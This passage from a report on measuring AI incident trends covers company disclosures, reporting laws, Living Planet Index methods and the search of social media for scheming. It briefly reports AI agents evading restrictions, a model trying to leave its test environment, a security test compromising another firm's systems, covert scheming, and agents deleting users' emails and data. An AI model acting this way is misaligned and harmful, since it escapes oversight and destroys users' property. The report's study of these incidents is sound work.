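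For 1,901 of the rest, the researchers had filings from before and after the incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk involved in its incident. The companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent, so nearly all of these incidents are in the databases because someone else reported them.

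Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The paper calls these incidents "missed", meaning missing from the filings. All 1,901 incidents are in at least one incident database, so the study can't show how many the databases lack. The share of missed incidents falls from half to 42 per cent when the researchers sort the risks into seven broad categories instead of 24 types.

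Disclosure varied with the kind of harm. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harm when it could cost them money. The manufacturer of a faulty car can be sued, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. The researchers didn't measure these costs, so their explanation is an inference.

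The filings also show that disclosure can grow without giving much information about incidents. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. But only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add details of the incident to its description of a risk, so most of the growth was in general warnings. Something similar happened with cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance in 2011. Earlier research had found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to be breached later, but this link weakened as companies began to disclose the risks regardless of their exposure.

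### Disclosures from AI laboratories

AI companies also run agents internally, often in tests that no outsider sees. Only 2 per cent of AIID's incidents happened before the system's release, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Reports in autumn 2026 showed how much the database could be missing. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

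The larger figure comes from unnamed sources and isn't comparable with a count of incidents. It includes tests as well as real-world use, and failed attempts to get around restrictions as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. Mills's sources said that most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm, so AIID's editors would probably exclude most of them. Even so, if there were 20,000 episodes and one in a hundred qualified, that would add 200 incidents to a database that had 362 for 2025.

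The editors would also have to decide how to count near-identical episodes. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to catalogue repeated failures of the same system as "variants" of a known incident, so a thousand similar episodes might add only one incident to the count.

The number of episodes also depends on how much testing a company does. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes. A company that doubled its testing would expect to find about twice as many, even if its models hadn't changed. Companies can avoid this problem by reporting rates. For example, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its secure test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of experiments. But these experiments used tasks the model couldn't complete without leaving,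 so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Disclosures tend to come in bursts because one discovery prompts people to look for more. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how an OpenAI security test in summer 2026 compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then quickly identified similar incidents of their own that they hadn't discovered or disclosed.

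The effect of a burst on a time series depends on how the database assigns dates. Suppose a database normally records 30 incidents a month. In October, a company reviews its logs from May to July and publishes 20 cases: nine from May, eight from June and three from July.

| Month | Before the disclosure | After, dated by incident | After, dated by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 30 | 30 | 30 |
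| May | 30 | 39 | 30 |
| June | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| July | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| August | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| September | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| October | 30 | 30 | 50 |

If the database uses incident dates, failures appear to surge in early summer and then subside, but April and August may look quiet only because the company didn't review those months. If the database uses publication dates, failures appear to surge in October. Neither series shows whether the agents' behaviour changed.

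AIID and AIM date their entries differently, so the same disclosure could produce an early-summer peak in AIID and an October peak in AIM.

Nowcasting couldn't have predicted such a burst, because past delays don't show when a company will search its old logs. Analysts can reduce the distortion by putting cases that companies disclose in a separate group. Within that group, they can compare months only if the company has reviewed all of them equally thoroughly.

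### Who must report, and to whom

As of December 2026, the main reporting duties in the EU and the United States are:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | National authorities | Originally August 2026 |
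| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | California Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | A new state office called DIGIT | January 2027 |

"High-risk" systems include many used in recruitment, credit and education. The EU has moved to postpone its rules for these systems until December 2027 or later, so most reports under Article 73 may be years away. New York's law isn't yet in force.

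The two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's, are much narrower than the EU's. Mengesha and colleagues note that they apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither would cover a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition. None of the three laws requires anyone to publish individual reports, although SB 53 provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

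Wei and Heim explain that since August 2023, providers of generative AI in China have had to report "illegal content" to the government and give users a way to report problems. Illegal content is whatever the state prohibits, whether or not it harms anyone, so this rule would produce a very different count than a duty to report harm would.

If many of the reports made under a new duty did become public, the count could jump in that jurisdiction alone. Suppose the EU and the United States each have 1,000 serious incidents a year, and 5 per cent of them reach a database, giving it 50 from each. A new EU duty then raises the proportion of EU incidents recorded to 15 per cent. The database now receives 150 incidents from the EU and 50 from the United States. The total has doubled and the EU looks three times as dangerous as the United States, though the number of incidents hasn't changed in either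 place.

If the reporting duty caused the jump, the jump should begin around the date the duty takes effect and be limited to the companies and types of incident that the law covers. If a company offers the same product inside and outside the EU, its recorded incidents should rise only in the EU. This comparison is less reliable if the company delays the product in the EU or changes it to comply with the law, because exposure and the harm rate may then differ too.

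A duty to report harm can also reduce it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. If an AI law had the same effect, each incident would be more likely to be recorded but the harm rate would fall, so the recorded count could rise or fall.

Companies may also have reasons not to report. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting voluntarily to a regulator, and Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't observe what happens when other people run openly available models on their own computers.

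Other industries deal with this by collecting reports from many kinds of people. In American aviation, reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife come from one main system and at least ten other sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of these collisions are reported. Air traffic staff contributed 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent that other sources had also reported. AI has nothing comparable, and the new American laws rely mainly on developers to report incidents, though a developer may never learn of an incident at a hospital or bank that uses its model.

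## What did critics of the Living Planet Index find?

Even if recording stayed constant in every region, an analyst could get the global trend in AI incidents wrong by combining the regional figures badly. Ecologists have argued over a similar problem in the Living Planet Index (LPI), which tracks the average change in monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians since 1970. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) manages the index with the conservation organisation WWF, which publishes it every two years. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, the monitored populations declined by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022.

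The Living Planet Index's figure of 73 per cent is the average decline across the wildlife populations it tracks, not the share of wild animals lost or the share of populations shrinking. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50 per cent of the 35,803 populations were declining, 43 per cent were increasing and 7 per cent were stable. Much of the criticism of the index concerns how such an even split can produce such a steep average decline.

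### The calculation

*Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (Ledger, Loh and colleagues, 2023) defines a population as a single species in a defined location, such as the vipers on one heath. ZSL's researchers collect population figures from scientific papers, online databases and government reports. They accept any series with data for at least two years if the collection method stayed the same throughout.

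For each population, they divide each year's size by the previous year's and take the logarithm:

*d* = log₁₀(*N*ₜ / *N*ₜ₋₁)

where *N*ₜ is the population's size in year *t*. They then average *d* across populations and use the result to update the index, which starts at 1 in 1970:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁ × 10^(mean *d*)

Suppose one population falls from 100 to 80 while another rises from 50 to 60. The base-10 logarithms of the ratios of new to old size are −0.097 and 0.079, which average −0.009, so the index falls from 1 to 0.98. If neither population changes the following year, the index stays at 0.98, because each year's value is calculated from the last. A final value of 0.27 means an average decline of 73 per cent.

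Averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean of the growth ratios, so a doubling in one population cancels a halving in another. It also weights a population of ten animals the same as a population of a thousand. If one population grows from 1,000 to 1,100 and another falls from 10 to 1, the total number of animals rises by 9 per cent but the index falls by 67 per cent.

*The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) sets out the real calculation, which averages in steps. The researchers first average the populations of each species, then the species in each of 57 groups, such as freshwater birds in the Nearctic (most of North America). They combine these groups into large biogeographical regions called *realms*, and the realms into separate indices for land, fresh water and the sea, giving more weight at both stages to groups or realms with more known species.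 The three indices count equally towards the global one.

For example, the Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and northern Asia) has 10.6 per cent of the world's land vertebrate species, and birds make up 43.3 per cent of the species there. Palearctic land birds therefore get about 4.6 per cent of the weight in the land index and 1.5 per cent in the global index.

Many series have missing years. If a series has at least six records, the researchers usually fit a smooth curve through them. For shorter series, they join the records with straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so any error in a record goes directly into the index.

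The index's researchers also recalculate the whole trend line for each report. The published decline was 69 per cent in the 2022 report and 73 per cent in both the 2024 and 2026 reports, but Ritchie explains that almost none of this change happened in the last few years. New data had shifted the entire line, and the researchers had stopped including non-native species after the 2022 report. For 2026, they added 14 per cent more African populations. The difference between two editions therefore doesn't measure recent change. Similarly, an AI incident database grows partly because its editors add old cases.

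### More weight for less monitored species

The older version of the index gave tropical and temperate regions equal weight and did not account for how many species each animal group contained. It showed a decline of 20 per cent from 1970 to 2012. When McRae and colleagues weighted the same data by numbers of species, the decline was 58 per cent.

In the Palearctic, the new weights turned a 38 per cent rise into a 30 per cent fall, and both results were statistically significant. The confidence intervals account for chance in which species the data include, but not for the choice of weights, so they could not show that different weights would reverse the trend.

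The change was reasonable because birds and mammals from Europe and North America dominate the data, and many of their populations are growing. If amphibians and tropical species are declining faster, an average that gives them little weight understates the overall decline.

The index's weights depend on how many species exist, not on how many are monitored. The 2017 data covered 492 of the 725 bird species in the Nearctic, but only 18 of the 2,480 reptile and amphibian species in the Afrotropics (roughly sub-Saharan Africa). Each monitored Nearctic bird species therefore stood for about 1.5 species, while each monitored Afrotropical reptile or amphibian species stood for about 138. A mistake about one of those 18 species affects the global trend much more than a mistake about one of the Nearctic birds.

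To test whether the groups with the least data were responsible for the steeper decline, McRae and colleagues removed every group with data for less than 1 per cent of its species. The decline became slightly steeper, though the difference wasn't significant. This is evidence that those groups weren't responsible, but many others also have little data. *Global monitoring for biodiversity* divided the same database into 488 combinations of country and animal group, and found that only 198 had more than ten populations.

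### A few extreme populations

Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, removed the 354 most steeply declining populations, 2.4 per cent of the total, from a set of 14,700. This changed a decline of more than 50 per cent into a slight increase. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations instead deepened the decline to 71 per cent.

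Removing only the worst declines would raise any average, so the slight increase isn't a corrected trend. The test shows how much the index depends on a few populations. Suppose 39 of 40 populations don't change and the other loses 98 per cent of its animals in a year. The index falls by 9 per cent, as it would if all 40 populations had shrunk by 9 per cent. Conservationists would need to respond very differently to these two situations.

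Leung and colleagues built a statistical model that separates typical populations from clusters of extreme decline or growth. They found clusters of extreme decline in 16 of the index's 57 groups, containing about 1 per cent of all populations. Typical populations, 98.6 per cent of the total, had almost no average trend, equivalent to a loss of about 1.7 per cent over 50 years. But they were clearly declining in three Indo-Pacific groups: land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals.

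The extreme trends were mostly in series with few records. Leaving out series with fewer than ten records removed all but two of the extreme clusters, but also 52 per cent of the data. Leung and colleagues suggest that some of the animals in these short series may only have been passing through the survey area. Alternatively, researchers may have stopped counting once a population had nearly vanished, or the places with the least monitoring may also have the least protection. If either of the last two explanations is right, many of the extreme declines are real, and deleting the short series would hide them.

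### Four records of one viper population

*Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) found that four records from one population of the viper *Vipera berus*, taken between 1974 and 1977, could reverse the trend for the entire Palearctic realm. Including them changed the final value of the Palearctic index from 1.721, a rise of 72 per cent, to 0.826, a fall of 17 per cent.

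During those years, this was the only population of reptiles or amphibians in the Palearctic land data, so its decline became the trend for the whole group. The calculation then averaged that trend with those for birds and mammals. If the three groups had equal weight, an 89 per cent fall in one would cut the index by 52 per cent, which is the difference between 1.721 and 0.826. Chaining carried this loss into every later year. Even if the vipers recovered after 1977, the index couldn't reflect it because their data series had ended.

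The four records had much less effect on the land index as a whole, lowering its final value by about 3 percentage points. Responding to the criticism in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, McRae, Marconi and colleagues explain that they have excluded this population from the published index since 2020. They now recalculate the index without individual populations and species to find and remove any that have too much influence. Toszogyova and colleagues reply that one population still represents a whole group in some cases, and that two or three can have a similar effect.

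The index team also tested whether sparse data from the 1970s explain the global decline. The index fell by an average of 2.5 per cent a year from 1970 to 2020. When the team started it in 1980, 1990 or 2000 instead, the yearly declines were 2.7, 2.8 and 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that a few bad series in the 1970s didn't cause the overall decline, but it can't rule out a bias that affects every decade. Critics have suggested several such biases.

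### Random fluctuation and short series

In 2021, Buschke, Hagan and colleagues argued in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index* that the index can fall when populations are stable on average. Suppose there are two populations of ten animals, and one gains five while the other loses five. The total is still 20, but the growth ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is 0.87, so the index falls by 13 per cent. By comparing the real index with randomised versions, Buschke and colleagues estimated that fluctuations exaggerate the global decline by 9.6 per cent, though they still found a substantial decline.

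Toszogyova and colleagues reject part of this argument. If both populations return to ten animals, the growth ratios are 0.67 and 2, their geometric mean is 1.15, and the index returns to 1. But the populations in the simulations drifted further apart instead of returning to their old size, and since a population can't recover from zero, all of them would eventually have died out. Toszogyova and colleagues think a falling index correctly describes a community in which many species are becoming rare. They do accept that fluctuations distort the ends of the smooth curves that the researchers fit to longer series, and they attribute the 9.6 per cent to this effect.

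They see a more serious problem in short series, which may end before a count returns to normal. Suppose a population always has three animals, and two separate series each begin with a correct count of 3. Because of counting errors, one series ends at 5 and the other at 1. The average of the final counts is still 3, but the geometric mean of the growth ratios is

√(5/3 × 1/3) = 0.745

so the index shows a decline of about a quarter in a population that hasn't changed. The error has to be large relative to the population for this to matter. If there are 300 animals and the final counts are 302 and 298, the index falls by only 0.002 per cent.

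The example also depends on the first counts being right. If errors are equally common in first counts, other series will go from 5 to 3 and from 1 to 3, and the four series together will show no change on average. A false decline appears if first counts are more accurate than later ones, or if series tend to begin when numbers are unusually high. High starts are plausible because, as Toszogyova and colleagues note, ecologists usually start with populations that are already established.

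Excluding series with only two records made the global decline about 14 percentage points smaller. This doesn't show that the declines in those series are false. Leung and colleagues concluded that random counting errors couldn't fully explain why so many extreme trends occur in short series. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025), written by the index team, acknowledges that uncertainty in population counts tends to bias a geometric mean downwards, and that the index's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

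### Counts of zero

Zero has no logarithm, so the formula fails when a population count is zero. The index team avoids this by adding 1 per cent of a series' average to every value in it. If the counts are 10, 10, 10 and 0, and the average leaves out the zero, the adjusted values are 10.1, 10.1, 10.1 and 0.1, and the final drop is about a hundredfold. Adding 0.1 per cent instead would make the drop about a thousandfold for the same counts.

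The current method limits the change in any one year to a factor of ten. McRae and colleagues point out that the critics switched this limit off, but also accept that it is arbitrary.

A zero at the start of a series produces a large rise, and a zero in the middle produces a fall followed by a rise. These effects would tend to cancel if zeros were spread evenly, but series in the database end with zeros more often than they begin with them. This is probably because researchers rarely start monitoring a place that has no animals. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the final value of the global index rose from 0.327 to 0.519, which reduced the decline from 67 to 48 per cent. The effect was concentrated on land and in fresh water, and the marine index hardly changed.

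Some zeros are local extinctions, which are the losses that a wildlife index most needs to detect. Toszogyova and colleagues argue that a growth ratio can't describe an extinction, so analysts should report extinctions and new colonisations separately. The index team prefers to keep zeros in the calculation because deleting them could hide real losses. The Canadian version of the index treats zeros as missing data because researchers inspected every series and judged that most zeros were probably missed observations.

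McRae and colleagues repeated the critics' analysis on a nearly identical copy of the data. Their results for 2016 show how much depends on these choices:

| Treatment of the data | Final index (1970 = 1) | Average decline |
|---|---|---|
| Current method | 0.38 | 62% |
| Zeros treated as missing | 0.62 | 38% |
| Zeros treated as missing, and series with fewer than five records removed | 0.75 | 25% |
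| The same, with the tenfold limit on and duplicate series removed | 0.71 | 29% |
| The critics' full method | 0.84 | 16% |

The critics had kept duplicate series and had split series wherever a zero appeared in the middle. These decisions, together with switching off the limit, exaggerated their result. But even after the index team corrected for them, the decline was less than half as large as under the current method.

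A more recent paper by Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues, *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*, isolates the effect of zeros. The group, which includes members of the index team, simulated stable populations. The index stayed close to 1, as it should, both with complete data and when the researchers deleted data wherever the real database has gaps. It fell when they instead inserted zeros wherever the real database has zeros. The number of zeros rose over the period, passing 1,000 a year by 1997 and peaking at 3,401 in 2013.

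The simulation shows that the timing of zeros is enough to make otherwise stable populations appear to decline. It can't show how much of the real decline is false, because some of the zeros in the real data are extinctions. It also left out the species weights and treated every population as a separate species, so its results don't give a corrected global figure. Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues note that the index still falls when they treat the zeros in the real data as missing.

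### Coverage against data quality

The index team's main objection to the critics' method is that it removes much of the data from the tropics. The method treats zeros as missing, splits series and drops those with fewer than five records. This removes 18 per cent of land populations in the Palearctic, 21 per cent in the Nearctic and 79 per cent in the Neotropics (mainly Central and South America), where only 172 of 811 populations remain.

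The Neotropics has more weight than any other realm in the land index, so its remaining 172 populations strongly influence the result. McRae and colleagues found that the land index then changes from a decline to an increase. Some of this improvement could therefore come from a change in which animals the index represents, rather than from the removal of errors. Excluding series with two records would also, in one of their examples, remove information on declines in African savanna raptors over 20 to 40 years.

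Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova, in their *Reply to* McRae and colleagues, answer that wider coverage doesn't help if the additional series are biased. They accept that the choice about short series may be a matter of taste, but consider it wrong to replace zeros with invented values in an index of growth ratios. They also complain that the team's choices to include sparse series, give thinly covered groups a lot of weight and treat zeros as steep declines all push the index down. This pattern is a reason for caution but doesn't prove bias, since more inclusive choices would also lower the index if the least monitored animals were declining fastest.

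Storch and colleagues would rather examine the trend in each series than combine them all into one average. Daskalova, Myers-Smith and Godlee (2020) did this for 9,286 populations in *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* and found that 15 per cent were declining, 18 per cent were increasing and 67 per cent showed no net change. These shares differ from the 50 and 43 per cent in the latest report partly because Daskalova and colleagues counted a trend only if it was statistically clear. Their 67 per cent can therefore include both stable populations and populations with too few data to reveal a trend.

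Nobody has a complete set of wildlife data to check these methods against. The title of the critics' 2024 paper refers to an "overestimation" of the decline, but in a later reply they agree that they can't tell whether the real decline is less severe than the index shows. They have shown that the result is very sensitive to the method and that some parts of the method can produce false declines.

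### Thin data and observer effort

Most of these faults come from how the index averages sparse data, not from changes in observers' effort. Each series has to use the same method throughout, which should keep effort fairly steady within it. The viper records would have distorted the Palearctic index even if all four counts had been perfect, so adjusting for effort, as ecologists do with casual wildlife sightings, wouldn't have fixed the distortion.

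Monitoring effort still matters in other ways. Some groups have so few series because much of the tropics has little monitoring. Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that continued monitoring can lower the index if it adds more zeros. In that case, extra monitoring does create a false trend, but only because of how the calculation treats zeros.

No averaging method can account for losses that nobody observed. Toszogyova and colleagues point out that people converted many habitats into farmland, plantations or towns before ecologists had studied them. Animals that disappeared from these places may never have entered the database, so the true decline could be worse than the index shows. The database also overrepresents protected areas, which contained 63 per cent of the land sites in the 2017 data, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

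Other choices could bias the data in the opposite direction. Ecologists often study species because they are at risk, and they are less likely to have records of recently established populations. Toszogyova and colleagues find it hard to judge which of these biases is larger.

### Averaging AI incidents across regions

An index that averaged the growth in AI incidents across countries could have the same problem as the Palearctic index. Suppose region A goes from 200 recorded incidents to 240 while region B goes from 1 to 4. With equal weights, the average growth ratio is

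√(240/200 × 4/1) = √4.8 = 2.19

which is a rise of 119 per cent. The pooled count rises from 201 to 244, or by 21 per cent. This table shows what happens if region B has a few incidents more or fewer in the second year:

| Region B's incidents in the second year | Equal-weight average | Pooled count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10% | +20% |
| 3 | +90% | +21% |
| 4 | +119% | +21% |
| 5 | +145% | +22% |

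A fifth incident in region B would add 26 percentage points to the equal-weight average, while one more in region A would add less than half a point.

Region B's increase could easily be due to chance. If each of its five incidents was equally likely to occur in either year, there would be a 19 per cent chance of at least four occurring in the second. If all incidents occur independently, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the equal-weight average runs from a 27 per cent fall to 6.6 times the first year's level. The interval for the pooled count runs from a 1 per cent rise to a 46 per cent rise.

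The pooled count is much steadier, but it mostly describes region A, which supplied 200 of the first year's 201 records. If region B has many incidents but records few of them, the pooled trend may be badly wrong for the two regions combined. Other weights might help, but five incidents are too few to give a reliable trend.

A chained index could also preserve the error. Suppose the only volunteer who follows region B's newspapers stops after the second year, while region A stays at 240 incidents a year. An index that averages whichever regions have data would stay at 2.19, much as the Palearctic index retained the decline from the viper data after that series ended. If the volunteer had continued and found one incident in the third year, the index would have fallen to 1.10.

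The yearly totals from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't have this fault, because they add up incidents instead of averaging growth rates. The fault could appear if analysts gave equal weight to the growth in every country, industry or type of harm, because some of these categories are tiny, such as socioeconomic and environmental harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification.

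Recalculating without influential series, as the LPI team does, would quickly expose the problem. Without region B, growth in the example falls from 119 per cent to 20 per cent, so an analyst would see that a region with only five incidents in two years accounted for most of the increase.

### When a region has no recorded incidents

Now suppose region B has no recorded incidents in the first year and three in the second. Calculating its growth ratio would mean dividing by zero, so an analyst might add a small constant to every count. Adding 1 gives an equal-weight average of +119 per cent across the two regions, adding 0.5 gives +190 per cent, and adding 0.1 gives +510 per cent. The choice of constant affects the average far more than the 440 incidents in region A do.

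Treating zeros as the LPI does would probably exaggerate the rise in AI incidents. Zeros in wildlife data are more common at the end of a series, where they pull the index down. In AI data, they are likely to be more common at the beginning, before anyone has started looking for incidents in a particular country or language.

A zero in an AI incident database is also weaker evidence than a zero in a wildlife survey. An ecologist who records no vipers has visited the heath and looked for them. The AI Incident Database lists the incidents contributors found, but not the searches in which they found nothing. Until Atherton searched the Kosovan press, for example, the lack of cases from Kosovo was no evidence that nothing had happened there.

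How much we can infer from an empty record depends on *p*, the probability that an incident is recorded. If incidents are recorded independently, the chance that none of *n* incidents is recorded is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 incidents leave an empty record, and the chance stays above 5 per cent for up to nearly 300 incidents. When *p* is 20 per cent, it stays above 5 per cent only for up to 13 incidents. If nobody monitors the country, *p* is zero and an empty record is compatible with any number of incidents.

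Database editors could make zeros more useful by keeping a log of the countries, languages and news sources they search each month. Analysts could then enter a zero for months when editors searched and found nothing, and leave months blank when nobody searched.

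## Can the volume of reporting be used to correct a trend?

AI incident databases don't log how hard people look for incidents, so analysts who want to correct for changes in reporting effort have to estimate it from something they can count. An *effort proxy* is a quantity that stands in for the missing log, such as the number of posts complaining about AI. If the proxy *A* rises and falls in proportion to the recording probability *p*, dividing the recorded count by *A* cancels *p*:

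*C* / *A* = (*E* × *h* × *p*) / *A*, which is proportional to *E* × *h*

If recorded incidents triple while complaints about AI double, the corrected estimate is a 50% rise in true incidents. This estimate depends on the assumption that complaints rise in proportion to the probability that an incident is recorded. Ecologists have spent years testing similar assumptions on wildlife records.

### How ecologists estimate unlogged effort

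Most wildlife records are opportunistic: volunteers note what they happen to see, without a sampling plan and usually without saying how long they looked. *Statistics for citizen science* (Isaac, van Strien and colleagues, 2014) lists four things that can each create a false trend if they change from year to year: how many visits people make, which sites they choose, how thoroughly they search on each visit, and how easy a species is to spot.

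The simplest correction is a species' share of all records in its group:

share = records of the species / records of the whole group

If twice as many people go looking for butterflies, records of every species should double and each species' share of the total should stay the same. This assumes that people search equally thoroughly on each visit, and that the group as a whole is stable. Suppose one species accounts for 100 of 1,000 records. If its numbers don't change but all the other species decline by 30 per cent, it will account for 100 of 730 records. Its share rises from 10 to 13.7 per cent, a false increase of 37 per cent.

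A share also goes wrong if visits become more casual. Suppose a thorough visit has a 40 per cent chance of recording the butterfly and a casual one has a 10 per cent chance. If casual visits go from half of all visits to 80 per cent, the proportion of visits that record the butterfly drops from 25 to 16 per cent, though there are as many butterflies as before. Szabo and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2010, which uses the number of species on each visit's list as a measure of thoroughness:

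log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × log *L*

Here *q* is the chance that a visit records the species, *L* is the length of the list, and *b* is the trend. In effect, the model compares lists of similar length. It assumes that a short list means an incomplete search, but a careful observer at a site with few species will also produce a short list.

Frescalo, which Hill published in 2012, is designed for older records that aren't grouped into visits. It relies on *benchmark species*, which are so common in a neighbourhood that anyone who looks properly should find them. Let *s* be the proportion of the local benchmark species that people found in a given period, and *f* the frequency with which the species of interest normally occurs in places like this one. The chance that a grid square has a record of the species is

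*P* = 1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)^*x*

where *x* measures how common the species is in that period relative to the benchmarks. Suppose *f* is 0.4 in each of 100 squares, and people found half of the benchmark species in the 1990s but all of them in the 2000s. A species that hadn't changed (*x* = 1) would have records in about 20 squares in the 1990s and 40 in the 2000s, so Frescalo would treat this doubling as extra effort. If the species had instead reached 64 squares in the 2000s, *x* would be 2. The method assumes that the benchmark species, taken together, have no trend of their own.

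*Target-group background* applies the same idea to maps. To work out what habitat an orchid needs, modellers compare the places where people recorded it with a set of background places. If they pick the background at random, the model may rate places near car parks as good habitat only because botanists often go there. They can instead draw the background from places where people recorded any plant. If *b*(*x*) is the effort at place *x*, records of the orchid are proportional to *λ*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) and records of all plants to *Λ*(*x*) × *b*(*x*), where *λ* and *Λ* are their true densities. Dividing the first by the second cancels the effort and leaves *λ*(*x*) / *Λ*(*x*). This works if the same people, with the same habits, record orchids and other plants. The ratio shows where orchids are common relative to other plants, so a place rich in all plants may look worse for orchids than it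 is.

### How the corrections performed

Isaac and colleagues tested 11 methods of estimating trends on simulated records, but didn't include target-group background. Their virtual landscape had 1,000 sites and 26 species over ten years. One species occupied about half of the sites and never changed, so any trend a method found in it was false. They altered how virtual observers behaved and generated 1,000 sets of records for each test. A sound method should find a statistically significant trend for that species in about 5 per cent of those sets.

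The plain count of sites where someone saw the species failed under almost every change. For three of the corrections, the table shows whether false trends became more common than under steady recording. The first is a version of the share method that uses the proportion of visits instead of the proportion of records.

| Change in the simulation | Share of visits | List length | Frescalo, with two five-year periods |
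|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visits doubles | No | No | No |
| Observers gradually stop favouring sites that have the species | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Short lists go from 60 to 90 per cent of visits | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Chance of spotting the species rises from 40 to 50 per cent | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Half of the other species decline by 30 per cent | No | Yes | Slightly |

All three corrections worked when only the number of visits increased, which is the problem people usually worry about. They worked less well when observers went to different places or found the species easier or harder to spot. Most of these failures got worse as the number of records grew, as in Archaux and colleagues' simulations.

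Frescalo was the steadiest of the three, but it was worse at detecting real declines than methods that use yearly data. Isaac and colleagues also warn that its results depend considerably on how the analyst chooses benchmark species and neighbourhoods. An occupancy model performed best overall. It uses repeated visits to estimate the chance of missing a species that is present.

In a test more relevant to AI, Isaac and colleagues simulated a 30 per cent decline in the main species, with half of the other species declining at the same rate. The list-length method completely failed to detect the decline. Lists became shorter because fewer species were around, but the model treated the shorter lists as a sign of less thorough searching. A correction that infers effort from similar species can't detect a change that they all share. If every kind of AI incident became more common at once, a method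 based on shares would similarly count the rise as extra reporting.

### Complete checklists

Ecologists can avoid much of this guesswork if observers log their effort. The bird-recording scheme eBird asks people for the start time, duration and distance of each outing, and whether their list includes every species they could identify. If it does, eBird calls the list a *complete checklist*.

Suppose birdwatchers report a bittern on 40 outings one year and 60 the next, a rise of 50 per cent. If they submitted 200 hour-long checklists in the first year and 300 in the second, they found a bittern on 20 per cent of outings in both years, so reports rose only in proportion to outings. We can calculate this rate because the birdwatchers also submitted the checklists without a bittern, 160 in the first year and 240 in the second. With casual records, nobody can tell whether an observer who reported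 no bittern looked and found none, or saw one and didn't report it.

Complete checklists don't remove every bias, because people still choose where to go and may get better at identifying birds. Even so, Isaac and colleagues think that small additions to volunteers' records, such as start and end times, would make the trends drawn from them much more reliable. An AI equivalent of a complete checklist would be a developer's report of every session with a coding agent, including the many in which nothing went wrong. People who post about AI on social media mostly leave those sessions out.

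### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, has come closest to correcting an AI incident count with an effort proxy. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory finds cases on the social network X. It looks for *scheming*, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

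They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, discarded 94.6 per cent of the total, leaving 183,420.

A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Only 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more and came from real use rather than experiments. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One event, in which an agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted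 a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts. The merging software also wrongly combined six separate cases of Claude deleting people's data into one, until a later review split them up.

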